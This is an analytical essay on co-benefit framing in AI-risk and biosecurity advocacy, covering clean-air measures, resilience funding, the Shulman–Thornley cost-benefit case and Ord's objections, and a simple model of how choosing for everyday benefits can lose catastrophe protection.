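# Co-benefit framing in AI risk and biosecurity advocacy: coalition-building and mission drift

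## What co-benefit framing is and which measures it is used for

In co-benefit framing, an advocate who wants a public measure for one purpose, such as protection against a rare catastrophe, argues for it mainly by pointing to its other benefits. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) or engineered pathogens (viruses or bacteria altered in a laboratory) argue this way. The events they fear have no precedent, and the people who control the budgets they need usually have more ordinary concerns.

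A school official, for example, may want cleaner classroom air so that fewer children are off sick. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Clean Air in Schools* (2026) collects the figures that such an official would need. In Milan, researchers randomly assigned air purifiers to 95 primary-school classrooms. Absences fell by 12.5%, or 1.34 days per pupil per year, at a cost of about $16 a pupil. In California, illness absence was 3.4% lower where ventilation was nearly twice as strong, and the researchers estimated that the same improvement statewide would bring schools $33 million in attendance-linked funding and cost $4 million in energy. But most of the studies are observational, and the largest school trial of air filters for asthma found no significant drop in symptoms.

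An advocate who fears an engineered pandemic may also ask for ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light. In *Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks*, Kleinwaks, Fraser-Urquhart and colleagues (2022) reason that a pathogen able to threaten civilisation would probably travel through the air, and that most airborne infection happens indoors. They estimate that mass use of all three measures would cut transmission of a measles-like pathogen by 68%, though they concede that nobody can yet estimate the effect on a whole population precisely. They put the cost of upgrading every commercial building in the United States at about $214 billion. They mention as an extra benefit that filtration would help people "even in non-pandemic years".

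Co-benefit framing is an attempt to bring about an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do but disagree about why. For example, an official and an advocate can support the same purchase for different reasons.

### Resilience measures and co-benefits

A resilience measure limits the damage once a dangerous technology or pathogen is already in the world. Classroom air filters, for example, slow the spread of a virus but don't stop someone from making one. For AI, the essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* distinguishes safeguards that developers build into a model from changes that society makes around it. Society has to adapt because safeguards fail and some developers leave them out. The essay's example is a system that writes convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. Even after this capability has spread, visible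 law enforcement can deter the senders, better spam filters can catch the messages, and insurance can repay the victims.

A co-benefit is a real benefit of a measure other than the one its advocate most wants. If a school installs air filters, fewer sick days are the main benefit for a school official but a co-benefit for someone who wants the filters because they fear a pandemic. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) similarly defines a co-benefit as any positive effect on one objective from a measure aimed at another. It used to have a separate term, "ancillary benefits", for the side effects of climate policy, but according to *Co-Benefits of Climate Policy* it has used "co-benefits" for both since 2018. Under either definition, whether a benefit counts as a co-benefit depends on what the person asking for the measure wants it to achieve.

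### Three reasons for the same measure

Advocates concerned about catastrophes can give three kinds of reasons for a measure. The everyday benefit is what the measure yields in an ordinary year, whether or not a catastrophe comes. The present-generation case is that the measure is worth its cost because it would save people alive today from dying in a catastrophe. The long-term case is that it is worth its cost because human extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

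Only the everyday benefit is strictly a co-benefit. The present-generation case and the long-term case are both based on how the measure affects the catastrophic tail, the rare outcomes that are far worse than anything on record and account for much of the expected harm. A measure's tail value is the amount by which it reduces that expected harm. An advocate who switches from discussing unborn generations to discussing the deaths of living people has changed the moral argument but is still talking about the catastrophe.

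The distinction matters because the benefits to people alive today may be enough to justify the measures. Shulman and Thornley test this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the cost-benefit methods US agencies already use. They suppose that a ten-year package of prevention and resilience measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters costs the United States less than $400 billion and lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population under nine billion, each American's risk of death then falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, which across 330 million people saves an expected 181,500 lives. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. About 80% of the life-years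 saved would go to Americans alive today. Their share of the benefit is worth about $517 billion, which exceeds the package's cost even if future generations are given no weight.

Most of this is arithmetic, but the 0.1 is a judgement that Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar rather than derive. On their cautious settings, and counting only benefits to people alive today, the package's costs would exceed its benefits if the true reduction were below roughly 0.08 percentage points. They think 0.5 is the better estimate, which would leave a wide margin.

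For pandemics, they also make an argument that doesn't depend on forecasting unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the annual risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in their package would cost. This benefit falls between everyday gains and protection against the most extreme catastrophes, because a pandemic like COVID-19 is rare but has happened before. Some public arguments for clean air also appeal to this intermediate kind of risk. An article in Chalkbeat (2025), an American education news outlet, called for schools to become as "pandemic proof" as possible before an epidemic of H5N1 bird flu, so that they could stay open and keep the public's trust.

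### A different practice: campaigning on a nearer harm

Co-benefit framing is easily confused with campaigning on a proximate harm (a harm from AI that people already see or expect soon, such as job loss or harm to children) in the hope that the pressure will also lead to wider AI regulation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) openly propose this second approach in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that voters rank AI low among public problems, which for now leaves policy largely to industry lobbies and officials, and that talk of extinction has not changed this. They would therefore mobilise people over jobs and children to create "policy demand" for structural measures against AI risks, including catastrophic ones.

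The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), by a technology founder new to the field, adds a division of labour in which the public makes the issue impossible to ignore and experts write the rules. Its main precedent is the UK's Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed after the death of Molly Russell, whose father spoke out about the harmful material that Instagram had pushed to her. The Act reached well beyond cases like hers. The founder expects something similar for AI, because testing, incident reporting and independent oversight would protect children and also restrain the most capable models. The founder concedes that the step from protecting children to restraining those models is unproven.

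The two practices fail in different ways. A filter that a school bought to improve attendance will still clean the air in a pandemic if it is powerful enough and has been maintained. A parent who campaigns for age limits on chatbots may stop once the limits pass, and someone then has to win a second argument before frontier models are regulated. Some cases are mixed. If a single incident-reporting duty covers both companion chatbots and frontier models, a law passed to protect children is already the law that advocates worried about catastrophe wanted. But evidence about one practice does not automatically apply to the other. For example, a survey of which AI harms lead voters to protest is little evidence of whether a school board will pay for ventilation.

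### Typical measures

Co-benefit framing suits measures with a use in ordinary years as well as in a catastrophe. These come up most often:

| Measure | Use in an ordinary year | Use in a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner indoor air | Fewer school absences, less particle pollution | Slower spread of an engineered airborne virus |
| Protective equipment such as respirators | Fewer infections among hospital staff | Essential workers can stay at their posts before a vaccine exists |
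| Outbreak detection, e.g. in wastewater | Earlier notice of influenza and other familiar diseases | Notice of a pathogen that nobody was looking for |
| Cyber defence for hospitals, water utilities and other critical systems short of money | Fewer ransom attacks and outages | Less damage from AI-assisted attacks on many systems at once |
| Manual fallbacks for power and communications | Service through software faults | A way to keep running after AI control systems become untrustworthy |

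Some of these measures have much weaker everyday benefits than others. Shulman and Thornley cite a proposed American network that would monitor waterways and wastewater for changes in the genetic material of any organism. It would cost about $18.4 billion to build and $10.4 billion a year to run, which routine influenza tracking alone probably would not justify. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) recommends both cyber defence and manual fallbacks for infrastructure, but admits that fallbacks are less efficient and cost money to keep alongside automation. Refuges designed to help civilisation recover from a catastrophe have the least everyday use. Shulman and Thornley class them as goods that do little for the present generation, so an advocate could not argue for them from everyday benefits alone.

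### Two published pitches

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, leads with catastrophic risk when it addresses donors. Its post *Building global resilience to AI risks* describes resilience as the layer of defence that remains after someone has deployed a dangerous AI system. The stated goal is to keep advanced AI from becoming an existential threat, one that could destroy humanity's long-term potential. Founders Pledge wants to raise what it calls the takeover threshold, the level of capability at which an AI system could disempower humanity. The post gives four reasons to fund this work: it adds a further layer of defence, it is useful against many threats at once, other donors neglect it, and it has better odds than prevention. The second reason includes protection from biological catastrophes and nuclear risks. These are co-benefits because the post is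 about AI, but they also concern catastrophes rather than everyday problems. The post also announces a grant of $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which stays close to the main concern by funding research on how the US government could detect and contain advanced AI threats.

Jackson, in a paper for RAND, addresses people who want their country to win at AI. He expects AI accidents to become a normal feature of economic life, so a country's gain from AI will be what remains after it pays for them. Resilience then becomes a competitive asset. In his hypothetical example, a country that comes second in the race to advanced AI but has 5% lower accident costs eventually overtakes the winner. He chose the numbers to show the mechanism, so they aren't evidence of how large a real advantage would be. He notes that writers on AI safety generally do not present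 their work as a contribution to competitiveness, and calls this "a missed opportunity".

Jackson sets extinction aside to concentrate on intermediate outcomes, but says in a note that this is no argument for ignoring the extremes. He also calls many resilience measures "dual-use protections" because better biosecurity, for example, would help against natural disease even if AI-specific biological risks never materialised. On this evidence the paper should not be described as co-benefit framing, since nothing in it suggests that he wants resilience mainly to guard against extreme outcomes. The same argument would be co-benefit framing if it were made by someone with that motive.

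The two pitches ask for similar measures. Founders Pledge wants ways to disconnect a dangerous AI system quickly, and Jackson wants kill switches for AI agents and data centres that can shut off one customer's system without shutting off the others. Their different reasons could still lead to different designs. A country that wants an edge over its rivals has little reason to share its defences, whereas someone worried about a global catastrophe would want every country to have them.

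Resilience has since become a funding category, and the OpenAI Foundation is among those running programmes under that name. The debate over how to ask for this funding centres on three questions. The first is whether co-benefit framing wins support that a plain account of the catastrophe would not. The second is whether the money is still spent on its original purpose. A school that buys air filters to improve attendance, for example, may choose a model too weak for a pandemic. Gradual movement away from the purpose for which an advocate sought the money is called mission drift. If the filters deliver 40% of the tail value (the benefit in a rare catastrophe) that the advocate planned, the share kept is 0.4. The third question is whether it is honest to persuade people with reasons that are true but are not one's own.

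## The case for seeking support on everyday grounds

Defenders of co-benefit framing can point out that a public body needs a majority to buy air filters, but the majority doesn't have to agree on why. An advocate who insists that a school board first accept the danger of engineered pathogens has to win an argument about pathogens before arguing for filters. Talking about sick days avoids that first argument, so board members who will never agree about the risk of a catastrophe may still vote for the filters.

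Governments already have methods for deciding how much to spend on saving lives, and these methods may justify spending large sums on protection against catastrophes without any appeal to future generations. Advocates who accept this can drop the most contested part of the long-term case, perhaps without losing much.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

The term "incompletely theorized agreement" comes from law. In a *Harvard Law Review* article, Sunstein (1995) describes how people settle legal disputes while disagreeing about fundamental principle. They agree on the result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, with no more theory than the case requires. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Two school board members who disagree about what the living owe to future generations could do the same by dropping that question and discussing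 which filters the classrooms need.

The parties to such an agreement share a low-level explanation as well as a result. A school official and an advocate worried about pandemics can both accept that filters remove viruses from classroom air and that fewer children then fall ill. They may still disagree about how strong the filters should be, because that depends on which virus each has in mind.

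Sunstein thinks these agreements are an important source of social stability and a way for people with different convictions to show each other respect. His lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* open with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who observed that people with different ultimate standards often agree about secondary ends. At the end, Sunstein suggests that incompletely theorized agreements also play a large role outside the law, particularly in democratic discussion. It is hard to generalise from courts to politics, though, because a judge has to decide the case in front of her, which pushes a divided court towards whatever its members can agree on. A legislature can leave a programme unfunded for years, and often nothing forces it to look for common ground.

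### Applying the idea to AI policy

The AI governance researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas apply the idea to a division in their own field. Some of their colleagues work on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and intrusive surveillance, and others on what much more capable systems might do later. Stix and Maas suspect people exaggerate the division, but they fear it could weaken both groups. Officials who watch experts quarrel may start to treat them as rival lobbies. Public ideas about AI are also hardening, and someone else may set the terms of the debate first, for instance by presenting AI as an arms race.

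Stix and Maas recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when people are unlikely to resolve their underlying dispute soon but share an urgent practical problem. They cite older technologies as evidence that unity helps. A public dispute among nanotechnology researchers in the early 2000s peaked in 2003 and left people with a caricature of the field. But the biologists and lawyers who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 agreed on shared standards for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A group of scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete policy goals, and Stix and Maas credit them with laying the groundwork for the 1972 treaty that restricted such systems.

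Three chosen cases can't establish a rule, and Stix and Maas say only that division "arguably" hurt nanotechnology. The missile case is still useful because the scientists in it agreed on policies, not just on wanting to make the world safer.

Stix and Maas expect the two groups in AI policy to agree on several policies, including action against AI-generated disinformation and limits on technology that lets authorities steer people's behaviour without accountability. People worried about the present would want such limits to protect privacy and political freedom, while people worried about the distant future would want them because a government with these tools might entrench its values indefinitely. Stix and Maas also cite Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, who suggests that measures for long-term resilience often bring significant near-term co-benefits, so people can support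 them without accepting the long-term reasons.

They admit that such an agreement has several weaknesses. Because the parties never examine what divides them, they may not know how far their agreement extends, and it can break suddenly when the technology or its effects change. An early agreement may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. Proposing such an agreement also assumes that AI policy is urgent and that the deeper disputes won't end soon, which others may deny.

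Vagueness is probably the most serious weakness of resilience measures. Stix and Maas contrast the principle that developers should ensure responsible AI development with a certification scheme that names its safety tests, on which people can really agree. They think agreeing only on the principle would be the worst outcome, because it would discourage people from arguing out their differences and wouldn't produce a policy.

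"Resilience" could easily become a principle of this kind. Suppose a hospital manager wants fewer ransomware attacks and an advocate fears AI-assisted attacks on every hospital in a region at once. Both can support "resilient hospitals". They might discover only when the money arrives that the manager wanted better data backups and the advocate wanted wards that can run for weeks without a network. If they had agreed on a list of equipment, they would have found the difference before anyone spent anything.

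### Who could join

Resilience measures could attract a wide coalition. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) take as given which AI capabilities developers create and how these spread, and ask how society can adapt. They describe a chain in which someone develops a capability, it becomes available, someone uses it dangerously, and an initial harm follows and leads to wider damage. Late in this chain, society can avoid the dangerous use by making it harder or more costly, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the wider damage. For AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, avoidance might include better detection of intruders, defence might include networks through which operators share warnings, and remedy might include spare capacity and plans for rapid repair.

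Bernardi and colleagues emphasise adaptation because developers become harder to control as AI becomes cheaper. The computing needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to an estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Rules that applied to every developer above a fixed level of capability would eventually reach very small firms and perhaps individuals, an outcome Bernardi and colleagues consider neither practical nor desirable.

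A person can accept this reasoning without any view about which danger is greatest. Bernardi and colleagues apply their scheme to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, and they say they make no claim about how likely or important each is. Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher and one of the three joint first authors, also co-wrote a well-known defence of giving overriding weight to the long-term future. The argument from falling costs doesn't depend on that view, so someone who cares only about the next election could also accept it.

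Supporters of open AI development have their own reason to join. Bernardi and colleagues point out that without adaptation, the main ways to prevent unacceptable harm from openly released models involve restricting their release. Making hospitals and power companies more resilient would let developers safely publish more.

Even people who reject the fear of superintelligence can support resilience. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University that AI is a normal technology, like electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before a new technology pays off. They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, an incoherent idea, yet they recommend resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic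 risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor's support does not extend to drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI would be hard to control, because they think such measures would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They could therefore agree with someone who fears an AI takeover that hospitals need better defenses, but oppose that person's proposal to halt AI development. Their limited support still helps advocates of resilience measures, because the two sides can improve a hospital's network without first agreeing on how fast AI will advance.

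In February 2026 PauseAI UK, which wants a global pause in AI development, organised a march in London with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against AI's existing harms. The route passed the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in King's Cross. PauseAI UK puts the turnout at around 300, with equal numbers from each group, and describes the march as the largest protest yet to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. It also considers the march a success in bringing together AI ethics and AI safety campaigners, who had historically opposed each other.

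The march had about 150 people on each side and no law for them to agree on, so it is only weak evidence that such groups could cooperate on policy. It also wasn't an example of co-benefit framing, since the groups could march together without adopting each other's reasons. PauseAI UK keeps its public message on human-level and superhuman AI, and values having its main demand in its name because this makes the demand harder to water down.

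A coalition for a global pause would still exclude Narayanan and Kapoor. Some of PauseAI UK's smaller proposals look easier for different groups to support. For example, it has been working on an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create a way to inform the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. A hospital manager, a campaigner against existing harms and someone who fears superintelligence could all want this.

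### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis would pay for

Longtermists, people especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often appeal to that future to argue for reducing risk. Shulman and Thornley think this argument is unsuitable for a democracy, because a government that acted on it would impose extreme burdens on living people for minute reductions in risk and would lose the support of most citizens. They would have governments use standard cost-benefit analysis instead, and they argue that the risk is large enough for this to justify much more spending.

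They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. No such event has happened, so they have no past frequency to use and rely mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. For the next century, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential) at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If these risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk per century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is the same in every decade.

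A catastrophe of this size would kill at least five out of every nine people. If everyone is equally likely to die in it, each American's risk over the decade is at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%. Some people will die of other causes first, so Shulman and Thornley put the average risk for US citizens alive today at about 1%, roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley call the estimates for AI the most speculative, and AI also contributes the most to the total. Without AI, the same method gives about 8% per century and 0.8% per decade, less than half the full figure. They also acknowledge reasons to think the danger is lower this decade than it will be later.

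The package of measures that they propose would cost $319.6 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. Ten years of the Biden administration's proposed pandemic budget make up $176.4 billion of this, and the national network for detecting pathogens in water another $122.4 billion. AI safety and governance take only $10 billion. The benefit follows from a short formula:

benefit = cut in risk × 5/9 × US population × value of a life ÷ (1 + discount rate)¹⁰

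Dividing by the discount rate reflects their assumption that the whole benefit arrives after ten years. The cautious settings described earlier, which include a cut of 0.1 percentage points, give a benefit of $646 billion. They also calculate a more favourable case, with a cut of 0.5 points, the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate. This gives a benefit of $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

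The overall level of risk doesn't appear in this formula, but it limits how large a cut anyone can plausibly assume. A cut of 0.1 points is about 5% of a 1.85% risk, and a cut of 0.5 points is about 27%. If the true risk were ten times lower, at 0.185% per decade, a cut of 0.1 points would remove more than half of it, which is a lot to expect of any package. It is more reasonable to assume that the measures would remove the same share of the smaller risk, in which case every benefit would fall tenfold.

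| Share of risk removed | Value of a life and discount rate | Benefit at Shulman and Thornley's risk | Benefit if the risk is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% | $7 million, 7% | $646 billion | $65 billion |
| About 5% | $11.8 million, 3% | $1.61 trillion | $161 billion |
| About 27% | $7 million, 7% | $3.23 trillion | $323 billion |
| About 27% | $11.8 million, 3% | $8.05 trillion | $805 billion |

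At the lower risk estimate, only the most favourable combination exceeds the $400 billion cost. To pay for itself on the cautious valuation, the package would have to remove about a third of the risk, compared with about 3% at the original estimate. On the higher valuation, it would have to remove about 13%, compared with a little over 1%. The package can therefore still be worth its cost if the original estimate is ten times too high, but only if the measures are very effective.

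A lower risk estimate weakens the case for some parts of the package more than others. A $10 billion programme of AI safety and governance would pay for itself on the cautious valuation if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. But much of that money would go to research and rules intended to prevent a disaster, which aren't resilience measures. The detection network, protective equipment and vaccines are in the expensive part of the package, so the case for them depends more on the risk estimate.

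An official who uses this calculation also has to accept an estimate of the chance that five billion people will die, and Shulman and Thornley want more public attention to that chance. They expect calls for spending to win little support while most people are unaware of the risks, and they ask those willing to bear the cost to "make salient the prospect of global catastrophe". The calculation leaves out only the claim about future generations, so it belongs to the present-generation case and is not an argument from everyday benefits.

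### What longtermists would give up

Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy, which assumes that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. If they are right, longtermists can argue for spending on cost-benefit grounds and give up very little risk reduction.

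They argue, in part, that both policies would fund the same measures first, because the AI safety work and pandemic defences that longtermists rank highly are also cheap ways to save people now alive. They also expect steeply diminishing returns, because each measure leaves less danger for the next one to remove.

They illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen will infect more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is then 1%. Safer laboratory research that halved the chance of an outbreak would reduce the overall risk by half a percentage point. A detection network that halved the chance of an outbreak becoming an existential catastrophe would reduce it by the same amount on its own, but by only a quarter of a point if research were already safer.

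All this is judgement rather than measurement. Shulman and Thornley graph how far the two policies overlap, but they say the graph isn't to scale and the position of each measure on it is provisional. They also compare amounts of risk, not the value of removing it. Someone who thinks extinction would be an overwhelming loss might spend an enormous amount to remove the last quarter of a point, so "almost as much" will satisfy that person only if the remainder is tiny.

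Shulman and Thornley make an exception for refuges. These shelters would save at most a small portion of the people now alive, so an analysis that counts only those lives gives little reason to build them. The two therefore want longtermists to make the long-term case for refuges openly and persuade citizens to pay for moral reasons. Governments could then include this willingness to pay in their analysis. There is some precedent for this: the US Justice Department once defended a rule on accessible buildings partly by citing what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay for it. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think would build extensive refuges.

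They take some encouragement from a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences. This shows that opinion on the question can change, though a moral judgement in a survey doesn't show that people would pay tax to act on it.

Shulman and Thornley also ask longtermists to commit, as far as they can, to asking governments only for spending that passes a cost-benefit test, including what citizens would pay for moral reasons. This commitment would apply in private as well as in public, and it would remain after governments had funded everything that passes. One reason is respect for the preferences of fellow citizens. Another is that people who suspect longtermists of wanting to impose heavy burdens may shut them out of politics, which would be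 worse for present and future generations alike. Shulman and Thornley compare longtermists, who have to be believable before anyone will cooperate with them, to a stranded traveller in a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The traveller gets a lift only if the driver believes his promise to pay later.

### Toby Ord's objections

Ord, whose estimates supply the risk figures, agrees that advocates should sometimes lead with the interests of people now alive, and that they shouldn't try to impose policies that no democracy would sustain. But he doubts that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify as much spending as Shulman and Thornley suggest.

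Ord first points to smaller and poorer countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and he thinks its government values a life at about a fifth of the American figure. The same package would therefore bring Britain about a twenty-fifth of the benefit. Even the most favourable American benefit-to-cost ratio, a little over 20 to 1, would fall to about 0.8, so Britain couldn't justify buying the package alone.

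Thornley answers that countries could share the cost. Ord replies that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even where everyone would benefit, so relying on them weakens the case. Thornley agrees but finds some cause for optimism in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to Cass Sunstein, the treaty succeeded because cost-benefit analysis suggested that the United States would gain by acting alone and gain more if others joined.

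Ord also objects that a government doesn't have to buy the whole package. If the package as a whole barely breaks even, some of the spending in it must cost more than it returns, and a government that follows the analysis will leave that spending out. Thornley concedes that a fuller analysis would have to deal with this, especially since he and Shulman argue that the measures make each other less effective. But the cautious calculation rounds the cost up, counts all of it at the start and uses the lowest value of a life, and he thinks each measure would plausibly pass on more reasonable assumptions. The ratio of more than 20 uses such assumptions, but it also relies on a cut in risk five times as large, which is a judgement too.

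A related worry is that analysts usually disapprove of large spending decisions that depend on speculative numbers. Thornley agrees that this is a major problem and wants better estimates. Meanwhile, he says, a speculative but unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That is fair, but it won't much help an official who has to defend the number to a sceptical finance ministry.

In their exchange about persuasion, Ord says that cost-benefit analysis is a weak argument to put to voters and elected politicians because it bores or even repels many of them. Concern for future generations can be popular, and he would use both arguments. He also denies that longtermism has to demand extreme sacrifices. In his view, a moral theory can give equal weight to people in every century and still limit what anyone may demand of the living, and longtermists can take political feasibility into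 account. His long-run target for spending on existential risk is perhaps 1% of gross world product. He sees nothing undemocratic in politicians leading the public towards a moral cause, as some did in ending slavery.

Thornley's reply narrows his disagreement with Ord. He says that he and Shulman are proposing a test for which measures governments should fund, and that advocates may use longtermist arguments if these help to win funding for measures that pass. He doesn't object to speaking up for future generations, but he opposes governments going far beyond what their citizens are willing to pay. He also maintains that the more moderate longtermist arguments give governments too little guidance, because they provide no threshold for how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars to be worth funding. Ord concluded that he and Thornley were not too far apart. On Thornley's account,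 the test limits what advocates may ask for but not the reasons they may give. Message tests could show which reasons persuade voters, but both men were relying on judgement.

Everyday benefits can still be added to the calculation. Shulman and Thornley count only protection against global catastrophes in their main sum, leaving out smaller disasters and any benefits in ordinary years. If the true risk is a tenth of their estimate, the package's benefits under the cautious assumptions fall about $335 billion short of its cost, and these other benefits would have to make up the difference. Protection against another pandemic like COVID-19, which they value at up to $32 billion a year, could cover most of it. But an official who buys the package on that basis has good reason to choose equipment suited to a virus like COVID-19, even if it would fail against something much worse.

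## The case that shared programmes neglect rare catastrophes

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), Gregory Lewis, a doctor who later worked on catastrophic biological risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a general reason to doubt that a measure chosen for one purpose will also be the best for another. In his example, Oliver thinks donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver answers that donating to the opera is best for that too. That would be a strange coincidence, and Eleanor may suspect that he chose the opera first and found the reasons later.

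Someone who wants air filters to reduce school absences and also calls them the best defence against an engineered pathogen is making Oliver's kind of claim. Such a claim could be true, but critics of shared programmes, which combine an everyday purpose with protection against catastrophes, think it usually isn't. They also expect the programmes to get worse at protecting against catastrophes over time.

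### What is best for one aim is seldom best for another

Lewis asks his readers to score many options on two aims and plot the results. If the aims have something in common, options that do well on one will tend to do well on the other, and the points will form an ellipse. The top option on one aim will then probably do well on the other, but it will rarely come top on both. One reason is that people who push hard for one result often sacrifice another, as elite runners do when they stop training to throw. The other reason is chance. If the aims are the arts and human welfare, for example, only one option is the best for the arts, but many are nearly as good, and one of those will probably happen to do better for human welfare.

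An earlier post, *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015), shows the same pattern in baseball. A pitch's speed as it leaves the pitcher's hand closely predicts its speed as it crosses the plate, but the fastest pitches at one point aren't the fastest at the other.

In a later forum debate about Lewis's argument, a participant gave an example from energy policy, saying that moving from coal to gas cuts air pollution about 15-fold but greenhouse gas emissions only about 2-fold. *The Role of Gas in Today's Energy Transitions* (International Energy Agency, 2019) supports the 2-fold figure, estimating that gas causes 50% fewer emissions than coal per unit of electricity, including the methane that escapes before the gas reaches the power station.

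The 15-fold figure looks too high, at least for deaths. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* gives 24.62 deaths per terawatt-hour from accidents and pollution for coal and 2.82 for gas, which makes gas about 8.7 times safer. Those rates come from a 2007 study of European electricity, and the true worldwide rates for fossil fuels could be four to nine times higher, but the ratio would not change if both rates rose by the same factor.

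The climate gain may also be less than twofold. Scientific American's *The Other Reason to Shift away from Coal* calculates that switching every American coal plant to gas would cut sulphur dioxide by more than 90%. But if about 3% of the gas leaks, the switch would hardly change the power sector's contribution to climate change. On any of these figures, switching to gas helps people's lungs much more than it helps the climate.

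Someone who cared only about air pollution might not choose gas. They could instead remove sulphur from diesel, which does little for the climate, or fit scrubbers to coal plants. According to *Characterizing multi-pollutant emission impacts of sulfur reduction strategies from coal power plants*, scrubbers reduce sulphur dioxide but increase carbon dioxide, because they make the plant less efficient. A measure that serves one aim well can therefore set back another, even when the two usually go together.

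Electricity is also a counterexample. In Our World in Data's comparison, nuclear, wind and solar power cause the fewest deaths and the lowest emissions, largely because none of them burns fuel. A commenter on Lewis's essay recalls a similar argument about vegan diets, that animals use most of their food to move and think, so raising them for meat both harms them and wastes land and water. Extremes can also coincide without such an explanation. *Why the tails (sometimes) don’t come apart* gives the example of Arnold Schwarzenegger, who reached the top in bodybuilding, film and politics. But an advocate's claim that one measure is best for two purposes is much better supported if a single mechanism produces both benefits.

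### How much tail value an everyday choice could lose

A simple model gives a sense of how large the loss could be. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real programme. Suppose an official has n possible designs, each with one score for everyday benefit and one for tail value. Both scores follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and the correlation between them is r. The official chooses the design with the highest everyday score. If m is the expected highest score among n designs, then:

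expected tail score of the official's choice = r × m

expected tail score of the best design for a catastrophe = m

With 20 designs, m is about 1.87. If r is 0.5, the official's choice has an expected tail score of 0.93, half of what was available. The loss in lives depends on how much the designs differ. If each unit of score represents a tenfold difference in tail value, the typical loss is 10 to the power of 0.93, or about 8.6-fold, compared with about 1.9-fold if each unit represents a doubling.

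The table keeps the tenfold assumption and varies the other two numbers.

| Number of designs | Typical loss if r = 0.2 | Typical loss if r = 0.5 | Typical loss if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5-fold | 3.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 20 | 31-fold | 8.6-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 100 | 101-fold | 18-fold | 3.2-fold |

Lewis likewise says that one option is more likely to be best for both aims when there are few options or the correlation is strong. He adds, crediting the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, that this is also more likely if a few options are far better than the rest. In this model, the tenfold assumption spreads the values out without changing which design ranks highest on either score, so it only increases the loss from missing the best one.

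The official's choice is still much better than a random one. At r = 0.5 it has about 8.6 times the tail value of a typical design, but about an eighth that of the best. This fits Lewis's view that whatever is best for one cause will probably be "pretty good" for another, which he sees as fertile common ground for people with different priorities. His argument counts against the claim that a shared programme is the best protection against a catastrophe, but not against supporting such a programme.

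Much of the loss also disappears if someone who cares about catastrophes has a say in the choice. Suppose the official adds the two scores and picks the design with the highest total. With 20 designs and a correlation of 0.5, the winner's expected score is about 1.62 on each measure. Compared with choosing on everyday benefit alone, the everyday score falls by a quarter of a point and the tail score rises by almost 0.7. The typical loss of tail value falls from 8.6-fold to 1.8-fold. Adding the scores wouldn't help refuges, because they would never reach a shortlist drawn up for everyday benefit.

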